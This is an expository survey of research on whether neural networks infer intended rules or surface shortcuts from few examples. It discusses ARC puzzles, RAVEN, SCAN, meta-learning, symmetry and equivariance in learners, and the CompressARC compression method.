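# Whether neural networks infer intended rules from few examples or only surface regularities

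## How few examples leave the rule open, and what symmetry means

Few-shot learning is learning a new task from a handful of examples. People do this routinely, and researchers have spent years trying to get neural networks to do it too. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training to fit examples. A handful of examples always fits more than one rule, and those rules can give different answers for the next input. So a network that has answered correctly may have found the rule that whoever wrote the examples had in mind, or a different one that has given the same answers so far.

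Much of the work on this question uses the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of puzzles on coloured grids. These puzzles are symmetric in that their colours are mostly interchangeable labels, and a puzzle turned on its side is still the same sort of puzzle. Some researchers build these symmetries into their networks, but a network with the right symmetries does not always infer the intended rule.

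### An ARC puzzle

Most puzzles have two to four demonstrations (3.3 on average) and a single test input. Each demonstration pairs an input grid with the output grid that the puzzle's hidden rule produces from it. The solver, human or machine, has to construct the output for the test input. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) introduced the format. A grid can have any height and width from 1 to 30 cells, though the typical grid is about nine by ten, and each cell holds one of ten symbols that people see as colours.

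The solver must choose the output's size and the colour of every cell, and one wrong cell fails the puzzle. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee (2024), in *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning*, put the number of possible outputs at 10^900, with ten possible colours for each of 900 cells, so random guessing won't work. Chollet allowed three attempts per test input, partly to allow for accidental mistakes and partly because a puzzle might be slightly ambiguous. ARC Prize (2025), the organisation that now runs the benchmark, allows two and also gives ambiguity as a reason.

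The original puzzles are now called ARC-AGI-1. Their successor, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), kept the grids and the ten colours but made the rules harder. ARC-AGI-3 replaced the static format with interactive games.

Chollet wanted the puzzles to test reasoning rather than schooling, so he restricted them to core knowledge, the psychologists' term for abilities that people have at birth or acquire very early. He listed four kinds. Objectness is the ability to see connected or same-coloured cells as a single object that persists behind an obstacle and can bump into other objects. Goal-directedness is the ability to see an input and output as the start and end of a purposeful process, such as a line finding its way round an obstacle. Number covers counting, comparing and sorting, with quantities up to about ten. Basic geometry and topology covers lines, symmetries, rotations, scaling, copying, and being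 inside or outside something. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* explains the restriction by pointing out that a puzzle containing written English would handicap both people who do not know English and programs without heavy training on text.

These priors keep the test fair, and a solver must also rely on them when the demonstrations do not determine the rule.

### Largest or red

In a made-up puzzle with three demonstrations, each input has a few coloured shapes on a black background, and each output keeps only one of the shapes.

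| | Shapes in the input | Shape left in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | red square (9 cells), blue bar (3), green dot (1) | red square |
| Demonstration 2 | red bar (6 cells), yellow square (4) | red bar |
| Demonstration 3 | red L-shape (5 cells), blue bar (2), green bar (2) | red L-shape |
| Test input | blue rectangle (12 cells), red square (4) | ? |

In every demonstration, the surviving shape is both the largest and the only red one, so "keep the largest" and "keep the red one" both fit. On the test input, "keep the largest" leaves the blue rectangle, while "keep the red one" leaves the red square. If the test input had contained a large red shape and a small blue one, both rules would have produced the same grid, and we could not have determined from the score which rule the solver was using.

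Other rules also fit, such as "keep the largest unless it is blue" and "keep the red one if there is one, otherwise the largest". Ten more demonstrations in which the largest shape is red would exclude none of them. One demonstration with a small red shape and a large green one would at least decide between size and colour. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), a benchmark of rule induction in text games, uses demonstrations built on this principle. In one type of rule, a character's role determines either the size or the colour of the result. If "ranger" appears only with "berserker", and the result is large and crimson, "ranger" could determine either one. Pairing "ranger" with a second role as well shows which one it determines.

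The demonstrations in an ARC puzzle do not always single out the intended rule. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (Moghe and Chin, 2026) describes one such puzzle, 3a301edc, in which the input shows coloured regions nested inside one another and the output adds a border around the outside. The correct rule for the border's thickness is geometric. If the innermost region is a square, the border is as thick as the square's side, and if it is an oblong, the border is one cell thinner than the shorter side. An arithmetic rule also fits all five demonstrations. It uses either the width of the gap between the regions or the difference between the code numbers of their colours, whichever is larger, with a special case for a single cell. On the test input, the geometric rule gives a thickness of four and the arithmetic rule gives five.

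Moghe and Chin had a language model, DeepSeek V3.2, write five programs for this puzzle. All five used the arithmetic rule, reproduced every demonstration exactly, and drew the same wrong border. In a second set-up, the model could go back and try a different kind of explanation, and one program in five switched to the geometric rule. Because the system submitted two different grids, it solved the puzzle. Moghe and Chin chose this case to illustrate their method, so it doesn't show how common such puzzles are, but it does show that a wrong rule can fit five demonstrations perfectly. A person looking at the puzzle sees colours and has no code numbers to subtract.

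*ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025) includes a milder case. A red box turns blue if certain blue lines would pass through it when extended, or possibly if they would only touch it. The paper's network produced one grid for each reading and submitted both. With two attempts, a solver can pass without deciding which reading is correct.

### Intended rules and shortcuts

The intended rule is the transformation that the puzzle's designer had in mind. A shortcut is an unintended rule that fits the examples but can fail on other inputs that the intended rule covers. In the made-up puzzle, "keep the red one" and "keep the largest" both fit the same three demonstrations, so which one is the shortcut depends on whether the designer was thinking of size or color.

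The word "shortcut" comes from work on networks with far more data. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) sort the rules a network might learn by how well they generalize. Some rules fail even on the training data. Others fit the training data but fail on fresh data from the same source. Shortcuts work on both but fail on data that differ systematically from the training data, while the intended solution works there too. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: classify by shape, by number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by position. The network used position, and when the experimenters moved the stars and moons to other corners,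 it did no better than chance.

People would go by shape, but nothing in the training pictures makes that the correct choice. Geirhos and colleagues write that the intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder". *ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026) makes this explicit. It describes 200 puzzles in ARC's format that draw on everyday things such as melting ice or candles on a cake. Where several rules fit the examples, it counts as correct the one that is most natural to humans and takes the least mental effort. This policy is sensible, but a rule that seems natural to a puzzle's designer may not seem natural to other people. One ARCANA puzzle encodes Kepler's second law (a planet's line to the sun sweeps equal areas in equal times). One participant in six solved it, and its designers call it a little far-fetched.

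On ordinary ARC puzzles, people usually infer the rule the designers intended. Two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Each puzzle has so few demonstrations that this agreement must come largely from assumptions people already hold. A network needs some substitute for those assumptions, and a preference for simple rules may not be enough. Chollet did not expect the simplest program that fits the demonstrations to generalise well, and in the made-up puzzle it is hard to say which rule is simpler, since "keep the red one" specifies a colour and "keep the largest" requires comparing shapes. Cole and Osman (2025), in *Don't Throw the Baby Out with the Bathwater*, expect extensive practice on ARC-like puzzles to teach a network to prefer the transformations that humans prefer, and to check a guess against all the demonstrations.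 They describe a puzzle in which the answer is the colour of the one line that does not cross any other. A solver might at first believe that the thinnest line matters, because the first few examples happen to support it.

### Raven's matrices and the reason solvers must draw the answer

Before ARC, much research on abstract reasoning in networks used imitations of Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test from the 1930s. The test taker sees a three-by-three array of figures with the last one missing and picks it from eight candidates. In 2019 a research group released RAVEN, a set of 70,000 computer-generated problems of this kind, on which college students scored about 84%. Other groups soon reported networks that scored higher.

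Researchers then found a flaw in how RAVEN's wrong answers were made, as Melanie Mitchell (2021) recounts in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*. The program that generated RAVEN made each wrong candidate by changing one attribute of the right one, such as its shape or shade. The right answer therefore had the most in common with the other candidates, and a majority vote on each attribute would find it. A network trained on the eight candidates alone, without the array, scored about 90%, where random guessing gives 12.5%. The researchers generated fairer candidates, and some of the earlier networks did much worse on them. Later networks have beaten the human average on the repaired versions too.

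ARC prevents this shortcut by making the solver draw the answer, so there are no candidates to compare. Odouard and Mitchell (2022), in *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks*, note two further precautions: the demonstrations are few, and Chollet wrote the puzzles by hand, so there is no generating program whose regularities a network could pick up. But drawing the answer only protects against shortcuts that bypass the rule altogether. A solver can still draw its answer by following an unintended rule, such as keeping the red shape. Chollet also warned that his 1,000 puzzles might overlap enough to let unintelligent strategies succeed.

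### Finding the rule and carrying it out

A wrong grid is also ambiguous, because a solver can infer the intended rule and still draw the answer incorrectly. In the made-up puzzle, a solver that keeps the blue rectangle, as the designer intended, but draws it one cell short gets no credit, the same as a solver that keeps the red square.

*Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks* (Deliège, Beger and colleagues, 2026) separates rule induction, which is finding the rule from the demonstrations, from rule execution, which is applying it correctly to the test input. An accuracy score combines the two, along with memory, since a network may have been trained on a closely related puzzle. These are hard to separate afterwards because the corpus supplies the correct grids without the rules behind them. Cole and Osman say that their network can identify the right transformation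 and still get a pixel or two wrong. Accuracy can therefore understate or overstate how often a network finds the intended rule.

### Symmetric rules and symmetric learners

In mathematics, symmetry concerns changes that can be undone. Two kinds matter for ARC. One is a permutation of the colours, which reassigns them so that no two become the same, for instance red to blue, blue to green and green to red. The other is turning or flipping the grid. A square has eight such movements: leaving it alone, turning it by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and flipping it across the horizontal, the vertical or either diagonal. Mathematicians call a collection of changes like this a group, because doing any two in succession gives another change in the collection, and each has a reverse in the collection. A grid's orbit is the set of all versions of it that the group can produce.

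Write g for one of these changes, x for a grid and f for a rule. *Test-Time Symmetrization* (2026) defines the two properties that a rule can have. A rule is invariant if changing the input leaves the output as it was:

f(gx) = f(x)

A rule is equivariant if changing the input changes the output in the same way:

f(gx) = g f(x)

"How many shapes are there?" is invariant, since repainting the shapes does not change their number. "Keep the largest" is equivariant because, if the grid is repainted, the rule keeps the same shape in its new colour.

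"Keep the red one" is equivariant under turns and flips but not under recolouring. The test input has a large blue rectangle and a small red square. If g swaps red and blue, applying the rule first leaves the small red square, which g then paints blue. Applying g first makes the large rectangle red, so the rule keeps the rectangle instead. The results differ, so the rule is not equivariant under this swap. Not every ARC rule should be equivariant under recolouring, because some puzzles require treating colours differently. In a real ARC puzzle that Cole and Osman show, red cells acquire four yellow corners, blue cells acquire four orange sides, and cyan and magenta cells stay as they are.

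What researchers build into networks for ARC is usually a symmetry of the learner, which is a different thing. Let D stand for the demonstrations and A for the whole procedure that takes demonstrations and a test input and returns an answer. The learner is symmetric if

A(gD, gx) = g A(D, x)

In words, if the entire puzzle is recoloured, demonstrations and test input together, the answer is recoloured in the same way and otherwise unchanged. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) gives a similar formal definition for learning algorithms in general. In that definition only the inputs change and the labels stay fixed, whereas in ARC the outputs are grids and change along with the inputs. Training usually starts from random weights, so two runs can differ. The definition therefore requires only equality in distribution, meaning that the probabilities of the various answers must match.

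A symmetric learner can learn "keep the red one". For example, a learner could find the colour that survived in every demonstration, then keep the shape of that colour. Given the three demonstrations, it keeps red. If we repaint everything so that red becomes green, it keeps green, as the equation requires. A learner that always keeps the largest shape also satisfies the equation. The two learners give different answers to the puzzle, so we cannot choose between the rules by symmetry alone.

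Symmetry does exclude some rules. If g leaves the demonstrations unchanged, so that gD = D, then A(D, gx) = g A(D, x), and the learned rule must be equivariant under g. Orange and grey appear nowhere in the three demonstrations, so swapping them changes nothing there, and a symmetric learner must treat orange and grey shapes in the test input alike. Red and blue do appear, in different roles, so the learner can treat them differently. This is called symmetry breaking, and here it comes from the demonstrations rather than the learner's own make-up.

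The arithmetic rule from puzzle 3a301edc depends on an arbitrary numbering of the colours. Renumbering them changes the thickness of the borders the formula gives, whereas a symmetric learner must draw the same border in a different colour. A learner that picks up the formula because the numbers fit is therefore not symmetric. Colour symmetry helps rule out rules about arbitrary labels, but not "keep the red one". To prefer size over colour, a learner needs a further reason, such as the penalty in bits that a network called CompressARC applies for every symmetry it breaks.

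### Building symmetry in, or training it in

Black is usually the background in ARC, so it makes sense to keep it fixed and permute only the other nine colours. There are 9! = 362,880 such permutations, and combining them with the eight turns and flips gives 2,903,040 transformations. A particular puzzle has fewer distinct versions, because permuting colours it does not contain changes nothing. The made-up puzzle uses four colours besides black, so it has 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 3,024 recolourings and, with turns and flips, at most 24,192 versions.

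One way to make a learner symmetric is to design the network so that no setting of its weights can violate the equation. *Approximation-Generalization Trade-offs under (Approximate) Group Equivariance* (2023) describes this as making every function the model can represent equivariant. The guarantee is exact and holds even before training. Geirhos and colleagues remark that a convolutional network could not have taken the position shortcut in the star-and-moon experiment. Such a network applies the same small filters all over the image, which builds the symmetry into the rule itself. A designer for ARC cannot do the same with colours, because the rules of some puzzles depend on a particular colour, such as red.

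The alternative is data augmentation, which leaves the network as it is and adds transformed copies of the puzzles to its training data. Cole and Osman shuffle the colours, rotate and flip the grids, and reorder the demonstrations. They apply each colour shuffle to the whole puzzle, which teaches the network to be a symmetric learner. If they recoloured each demonstration separately, the surviving shape would be red in one and green in the next, so "keep the red one" would no longer fit and only a rule based on size would. The network would then learn that colour never matters, and it would fail every puzzle where colour does.

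Even after augmentation, a single network may respond differently to a recolouring it has not seen. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) proves that if the random starting weights favour no transformed version of an input over another, and training uses every transformation in the group, then the average prediction over many such networks is exactly equivariant throughout training. Full augmentation is impossible for infinite groups, such as all rotations in space. For ARC it is possible but would require up to 2.9 million copies of each puzzle, so in practice people train on a sample.

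Cole and Osman also use symmetry when the network answers. They turn or flip the test puzzle in several ways, collect an answer to each version, undo the turn or flip, and take the most common grid. Their main network, a modest-sized language model, solved 5% of the private test puzzles on its own. It solved 13% with this voting and a wider search over possible answers, and 39% when they also updated its weights on the transformed demonstrations of each test puzzle (test-time training). The last step combines symmetry with practice on the puzzle itself, so the gain does not measure symmetry's contribution.

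### How to tell which rule a network has learned

Accuracy on ordinary test inputs shows little about which rule a network has learned, so researchers look for other evidence. The most direct test uses new inputs for which the candidate rules give different answers, like the large blue rectangle. Odouard and Mitchell did something similar with two networks trained on RAVEN. They wrote new problems about sameness and progression, two concepts that had appeared in both networks' training. One network's accuracy fell from 73% on the standard test to 49% on sameness and 44% on progression, and the other's fell from 89% to 62% and 68%. Both networks score each candidate answer separately, so the flaw in RAVEN's wrong answers cannot explain the original scores. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) applies the same idea to ARC, with puzzles grouped by concept. Such tests can expose a shortcut only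 if the experimenter has thought of it or has varied the inputs enough to find it by chance.

Changing the symbols is a test that takes less work to run. An experimenter permutes the colours, or replaces familiar digits with unfamiliar characters, and checks whether the network's answer changes to match. A network that fails was relying on particular symbols, but one that passes may still be keeping the red shape, for the reason given above.

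Testing a network on larger grids or more objects than it has seen tests whether it has learned a general procedure or something fitted to one scale. The rule "keep the largest" works on a grid of any size. But a network that fails on a larger grid may have the right rule and be unable to carry it out at that size, so the distinction between induction and execution matters here too.

Researchers can also look for the rule inside a network with a linear probe, a simple statistical model that tries to predict the rule from the numbers the network computes on the way to its answer. Deliège and colleagues use probes on networks that store a separate vector for each puzzle. A successful probe shows that the network contains information about the rule, but the network might not use it.

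Experimenters can also ask a language model to state its rule in words and compare that rule with the one the designer intended, even when the model's grid is wrong. This evidence is limited because the model may have produced its grid some other way.

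## Learning invented words from a few examples

Verbs are interchangeable in much the same way as ARC's colours. Someone who learns a new verb, "dax", also understands "dax twice", because "twice" changes the meaning of every verb in the same way. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that nothing about neural networks guarantees this kind of ability, which they called systematicity. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) gives the example that someone can understand "John saw Mary" if and only if they can understand "Mary saw John".

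Two groups of researchers later tried to give networks this ability using the same symmetry, swapping words for other words. One group built the symmetry into the network in 2020, and the other used training to instill it in 2023.

### A verb seen only on its own

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) turned the "dax" example into a benchmark called SCAN. A network has to translate commands in simplified English into sequences of actions. "Jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP, and "jump around right" becomes RTURN JUMP repeated four times. SCAN has 13 words and 6 actions, and its grammar allows 20,910 commands, each with one correct translation.

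Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, which read and write a sequence one item at a time and were then the usual choice for translation. When they picked the training commands at random, the best network trained on 80% of the commands got 99.8% of the unseen ones right, and training on only 4% was enough to get about 93% right. But with a random split, nearly every test command closely resembles commands in the training set.

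The "add jump" split removes those related commands from training. In training, "jump" appears only on its own, translated as JUMP, while the other verbs appear in all kinds of combinations. The test commands are the combinations that include "jump", such as "jump twice" or "jump opposite left and run twice". The best network got 1.2% of them right.

The same experiment with "turn left" as the isolated command gave 90.3% accuracy. LTURN also occurs in the translations of "walk left" and many other commands, so the network was often trained to produce it, whereas JUMP occurred nowhere else. The network's internal vectors fit this explanation. On a similarity scale where 1 means that two vectors point the same way, the nearest neighbour of "run" was "look", at 0.73, while the nearest neighbour of "jump" was "run", at 0.15.

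The training commands don't rule out a language in which "jump" is an irregular verb. Lake and Baroni accepted that a network might lack evidence that jumping is the same kind of action as walking, so they added combined "jump" commands to the training set. With 8 of these, their best network for this task got 38.3% of the others right, and with 32 it got 88.4%. A person would probably need fewer. The success with "turn left" was also inconsistent, since one network could translate "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

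### Symmetry in the design

*Permutation Equivariant Models for Compositional Generalization in Language* (Gordon, Lopez-Paz and colleagues, 2020) proposed that this kind of generalisation is a form of equivariance. Swapping "jump" and "run" in a SCAN command swaps JUMP and RUN in its translation.

They designed a recurrent network that is equivariant in this way whatever its weights are. At each word, the network computes one version of its internal state for every permutation in the group. Swapping two verbs only reorders these versions, and the output layer turns the reordering into the matching swap of actions. If such a network translates "run twice" as RUN RUN, it has to translate "jump twice" as JUMP JUMP, so it cannot represent a language in which "jump" is irregular.

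The network scored 100% on the random split and about 99% on "add jump". It scored 92% on "around right", where training includes "around left" but not "around right", this time with a swap of left and right built in. As *Efficient Model-Agnostic Multi-Group Equivariant Networks* (2023) points out, "add jump" and "around right" each need only a two-element symmetry group, so very little built-in symmetry was enough.

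But the equivariant network did poorly on the length split, where the training commands require at most 22 actions and the test commands require 24 to 48. It scored about 16%, while the best of Lake and Baroni's ordinary networks scored 20.8%. Swapping verbs doesn't turn a short command into a long one, so the symmetry provides no information about long commands.

The designer also has to know the language fairly well beforehand, to specify which words are interchangeable and which swap of actions goes with which swap of words. The design works because SCAN's rule treats all verbs alike, which ARC's rules do not always do with colours.

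### Symmetry through practice

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, changed the network's training rather than its design. They used a small transformer, the design behind today's language models, with about 1.4 million weights. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality, trains it on 100,000 episodes. Each episode has its own tiny language, up to 14 demonstrations (which they call study examples) and 10 test inputs. A word that means red in one episode may mean green or "repeat three times" in the next. Memorising meanings therefore doesn't help, and the network has to work them out from the demonstrations. Its weights stay fixed after training.

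Lake and Baroni also gave one such language to people. Here is a shortened version. The last line is a test input made up for illustration.

| Command | Output | What the word does |
|---|---|---|
| dax | RED | names a colour |
| wif | GREEN | names a colour |
| lug | BLUE | names a colour |
| dax fep | RED RED RED | "fep" repeats the word before it three times |
| wif blicket dax | GREEN RED GREEN | "blicket" alternates its two neighbours |
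| dax kiki lug | BLUE RED | "kiki" swaps what comes before and after it |
| wif blicket dax kiki lug | BLUE GREEN RED GREEN | "kiki" applies to the results of the other words |
| lug kiki dax fep | ? | |

"Kiki" swaps the outputs of the phrases on either side of it. "Lug" gives BLUE and "dax fep" gives RED RED RED, so the answer is RED RED RED BLUE.

But "kiki puts blue first" also fits every line of this shortened table, and it gives BLUE RED RED RED. Symmetry doesn't exclude that rule, just as it didn't exclude "keep the red one". The training counts against it, because the rules in all 100,000 episodes only copy and rearrange whatever stands next to the function word. None of them depends on a particular colour, so a network would have gained nothing by looking for colour rules.

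Lake and Baroni compared the network with 25 people, who saw 14 demonstrations and answered 10 test inputs. The people answered correctly 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% of the time when the output was longer than any in the demonstrations. The network scored 82.4% and 77.8% when it sampled its answers according to their probabilities. When it always gave its most probable answer, the best of ten training runs got everything right. An ordinary transformer trained on just the 14 demonstrations got nothing right in any of ten runs.

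The network also made human-like mistakes. People sometimes gave one colour per word, as if "fep" were a colour too, and this accounted for 24.4% of their errors and 56.3% of the network's. They also sometimes kept the outputs in the order of the words, which in the example would again give BLUE RED RED RED. People have these habits even without demonstrations. When Lake and Baroni asked 29 other people to guess the meanings of invented phrases with no demonstrations, 17 gave each word its own colour and went from left to right. The network learned the mistakes from its training, in which Lake and Baroni replaced the correct answers for a fifth of the test inputs with answers generated by imitating such mistakes. The resemblance shows that a network can learn human biases along with the rules, which is useful for modelling people but is no evidence that it reasons as they do.

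Each SCAN episode shuffled the words of the existing training set. One random permutation reassigned "jump", "run", "walk", "look", "left" and "right", and another reassigned the six actions, giving 720 × 720 = 518,400 combinations. *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy* (2025) describes this as using augmented data to encode the same verb equivariance as Gordon and colleagues' network. It resembles Cole and Osman's shuffling of colours across a whole ARC puzzle. But because the two permutations are independent, the network has to infer how the words and actions pair up from ten demonstrations. For "add jump", one of those demonstrations is always "jump" with its translation JUMP.

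The meta-trained network got 99.78% of "add jump" and 99.96% of "around right" correct, but nothing on the length split. The same kind of transformer trained without the episodes got less than 1% of "add jump" correct. On COGS, a benchmark that requires translating English sentences into logical formulas, the meta-trained network handled new words with under 1% error but failed completely on three kinds of new sentence structure. Training the symmetry in, like building it in, helped with new words in familiar places but not with length.

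### What the network had practised

The main criticism of the 2023 result is that the training episodes already contained the kind of generalisation the test was meant to measure. Lake and Baroni held 200 languages out of training to check the network. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) compared only the forms of the rules, ignoring which word means what, and found that 179 of the 200 languages used a combination of function rules that had already occurred in training. In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) counted 178 and found only one language with a rule form absent from training. A network could therefore do well by recognising a familiar pattern and filling in new colours.

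Lake and Baroni had acknowledged much of this in the original paper. They wrote that the method works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if the test inputs go beyond that episode's demonstrations, but that meta-learning alone won't let a standard network generalize to episodes unlike those in training. They don't regard this limit as a defeat because, in their view, systematicity is a skill that grows with incentive and practice. They note that children also get better at combining words between infancy and pre-school.

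Willkomm and colleagues trained a copy of the network and tested it further, and some of their findings fit what Lake and Baroni predicted. In one test, the demonstrations together implied that "dax" stood for two colours, BLUE YELLOW. The network reproduced every demonstration but answered "dax" alone with a single colour. No language that fits the demonstrations gives that answer. Every such word had stood for exactly one colour in training, so this is the sort of failure Lake and Baroni predicted.

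Another result is harder to explain that way. Willkomm and colleagues used two function words, one that reverses its arguments and one that keeps them in order. The network had seen both kinds of rule in training, and the demonstrations showed the two words alone and combined. The test inputs chained reverse, keep, and reverse, and the network got none of them right. Yet when the experimenters posed the inner part and the outer step as separate questions, it got both right in 98.8% of cases. For the full chain, it usually gave the answer that reversing three times would produce. Accuracy also fell as inputs got longer within the range of lengths used in training, from 98.4% for two words to 64.5% for eight.

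This seems like good evidence that the network doesn't apply its rules as general procedures. It is weaker evidence that people differ from the network, because we don't know how people would do on these chains, and people got a fifth of the original test inputs wrong.

### From words to coloured grids

Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional-ARC*, applied the method to ten-by-ten ARC-style grids. Each grid contains one or two objects, and three cues determine what happens to an object: its shape, its colour, and whether a particular second object is present. In one episode, objects of a certain shape rotate clockwise, objects of a certain colour move one cell to the right, and objects with a certain neighbour grow to the left. The cues and their effects change between episodes.

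The network receives 12 demonstrations, six with a single cue and six with two cues. The test input has all three cues, so the network must combine three changes that the demonstrations show only singly or in pairs. The test episodes also use sets of three changes that never occurred together in training. For example, the network may have trained on moving, rotating and reflecting an object, and then be tested on moving, rotating and extending one.

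The network has no built-in colour symmetry. It receives each grid as blocks of two by two cells, and each of the 10,000 possible colourings of a block has its own vector. At the start of training, a red block and the same block in blue are as unrelated as any two blocks, so the network has to learn the connection from the episodes.

| Solver | Exactly right, from single cues and pairs |
|---|---|
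| GPT-4o | 0.99% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.66% |
| o3-mini | 0.53% |
| 8-billion-weight ARC model | 0.70% |
| The same model with test-time training | 78.20% |
| Meta-trained network, 5.7 million weights | 78.26% |

The ARC model in the table comes from the winning entry in the 2024 ARC Prize. The small network averaged 86.73% over four splits of the data into training and test episodes. The three general-purpose models are from 2024 and early 2025 and are long out of date. They also had no practice in this format, while the small network had trained on 82,908 episodes of it, so little can be concluded from the gap about language models in general. The comparison with test-time training is more interesting because the large model needed to update its weights on the demonstrations, while the small network did as well with its weights fixed.

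When the small network was wrong, it rarely applied only one or two of the three changes. The object usually had the right colour but the wrong shape. This looks more like a failure to carry out the rule than to find it, though a wrong guess about one of the changes could also produce a wrong shape.

The criticism of the word experiments applies here too, because every training episode requires the step from pairs to triples, even though the particular set of three changes is new. When Mondorf and colleagues left the pairs out of the demonstrations, accuracy dropped to 21.01%, with large differences between the four divisions of the data. Willkomm and colleagues take this as a sign that the network depends on practised combinations, while Mondorf and colleagues suggest that combining three changes from scratch is simply harder. The pairs might also help by showing how two changes interact,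 since rotating an object and then extending it to the left can give a different result from extending it first.

In a related experiment, *On-the-fly Weight Generation* (2026) tested whether a network could combine transformations in one-dimensional ARC puzzles, in which each grid is a single row of cells. It used a hypernetwork, a network that produces the weights for another network. Training covered transformations such as mirroring a row or removing stray cells one at a time. The test required two in succession, in ten pairings absent from training. The better of two versions got about three quarters of the cells right but only 1% of whole rows. This network differs from Mondorf and colleagues' in too many ways for a clean comparison, but both Lake and Baroni and their critics would expect a network that wasn't trained on combinations to fail this test.

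## CompressARC: a network trained on a single puzzle

CompressARC is trained only on the puzzle it has to solve, whereas the networks of Lake and Baroni and of Mondorf and colleagues were trained on tens of thousands of small problems before being tested. In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu (2025) set a network's 76,000 weights at random and train it for 2,000 steps on one ARC puzzle with its answer missing. They start again from random weights for the next puzzle. Each puzzle takes about 20 minutes on a gaming graphics card. The method solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, and it won third place in the competition's paper awards, according to *ARC Prize 2025*.

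CompressARC has no earlier puzzles to teach it what ARC rules are usually like, so if it finds the intended rule, the reason must be its design. Liao and Gu combined built-in ARC symmetries with a training objective that favours short descriptions.

### Compressing a puzzle

Liao and Gu start from code golf, the game of writing the shortest program that does a job. Here the program must print every ARC puzzle in full, but it can put any grid in place of a missing answer, so the shortest program prints whichever grids take the least code. If a few lines already turn every demonstration's input into its output, running them on the test input takes less code than adding special instructions for it. Liao and Gu therefore expect the shortest program to print the right answer. This is a version of Occam's razor, and statisticians call the general approach minimum description length.

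Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Liao and Gu fix most of the program in advance. It contains a neural network that turns a set of numbers, z, into a complete set of grids. For each puzzle, the program also needs the network's weights, a code that picks out z, and a second code that corrects whatever the network gets wrong. Training tries to make the two codes short:

1. Start with random weights, and with a mean and a variance for every number in z.
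2. Draw z from N(μ, Σ), the normal distribution with those means and variances.
3. Run the network on z. It produces a probability for every colour in every cell of every grid, including the input grids and the missing answer.
4. Compute the loss, L = KL(N(μ, Σ) ‖ N(0, I)) + cross-entropy on the known grids.
5. Adjust the means, variances and weights slightly to reduce L, and go back to step 2.

The network never receives a grid as input. The puzzle affects it only through the loss, which doesn't include the missing answer.

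The cross-entropy is the length of the correcting code. A cell adds one bit if the network gave its true colour a probability of 1/2, three bits if the probability was 1/8, and none if it was 1.

The other term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the distribution of z, N(μ, Σ), has moved from the standard normal distribution, N(0, I), which is pure noise. It approximates the length of the code for z. If a sender and a receiver share a long list of standard normal draws, the sender can go down the list until one can serve as a draw from N(μ, Σ), then transmit its position. The number of tries grows roughly as e to the power of the KL divergence, so the position takes about as many bits to write as the divergence measured in bits. A number in z whose mean moves from 0 to 2 while its variance stays at 1 adds about 2.9 bits, and one that keeps the standard normal distribution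 adds none.

CompressARC minimises the expected length of a compressed file without producing one, because finding the codes would take far too long. Throughout training, it collects the grids the network produces for the missing answer, gives almost no weight to those from the first 150 steps, and submits roughly the two most frequent.

### What it costs to tell colours apart

The network is equivariant to recolouring. If a recolouring g reorders the parts of z that belong to each colour, the output grids are recoloured in the same way, whatever the weights. This equivariance puts a lower limit on the loss.

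Suppose first that z is pure noise. Reordering independent standard draws doesn't change their probability, so z and gz are equally likely. The network must then produce a puzzle x and its recoloured version gx with the same probability:

p(gx) = p(x)

If x has N different versions in its orbit, all N are equally likely, and their probabilities add up to at most 1. No version can be likelier than 1/N, so its code needs at least this many bits:

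−log₂ p(x) ≥ log₂ N

A puzzle with five colours in distinct roles has 5! = 120 recolourings, so encoding it takes at least log₂ 120, or about 6.9 bits. Training can't lower this minimum. It can shift the distribution of z until the network nearly always outputs the right colours, but this raises the KL term. By a standard inequality for models of this kind, the sum of the KL term and the average cross-entropy is never below −log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the probability of the puzzle when z is pure noise. Liao and Gu describe the effect informally, saying that the network needs more bits when z breaks a larger symmetry.

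In the made-up puzzle from the first section, the known grids are identical under "keep the largest" and "keep the red one", so the lower limit is the same for both. With four colours in distinct roles, it is log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits. Any difference must come from the step between inputs and outputs. "Keep the largest" treats all colours alike, so this step needs no information about colour. "Keep the red one" must specify one of four colours, which takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A network could also memorise the surviving colour for each demonstration, choosing among three colours, then two, then three. That takes log₂ 18, or about 4.2 bits, and the number of bits grows with every further demonstration. The objective therefore favours a single rule over a list of answers, and it favours size over colour by two bits, equivalent to odds of four to one.

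This count is idealised, and in practice even the two bits may be unnecessary. CompressARC has to reproduce the input grids as well as the outputs, so z must already distinguish the colours to some extent. Red is also the only colour that appears in every grid, and the network may be able to use the information already in z to pick it out without extra bits.

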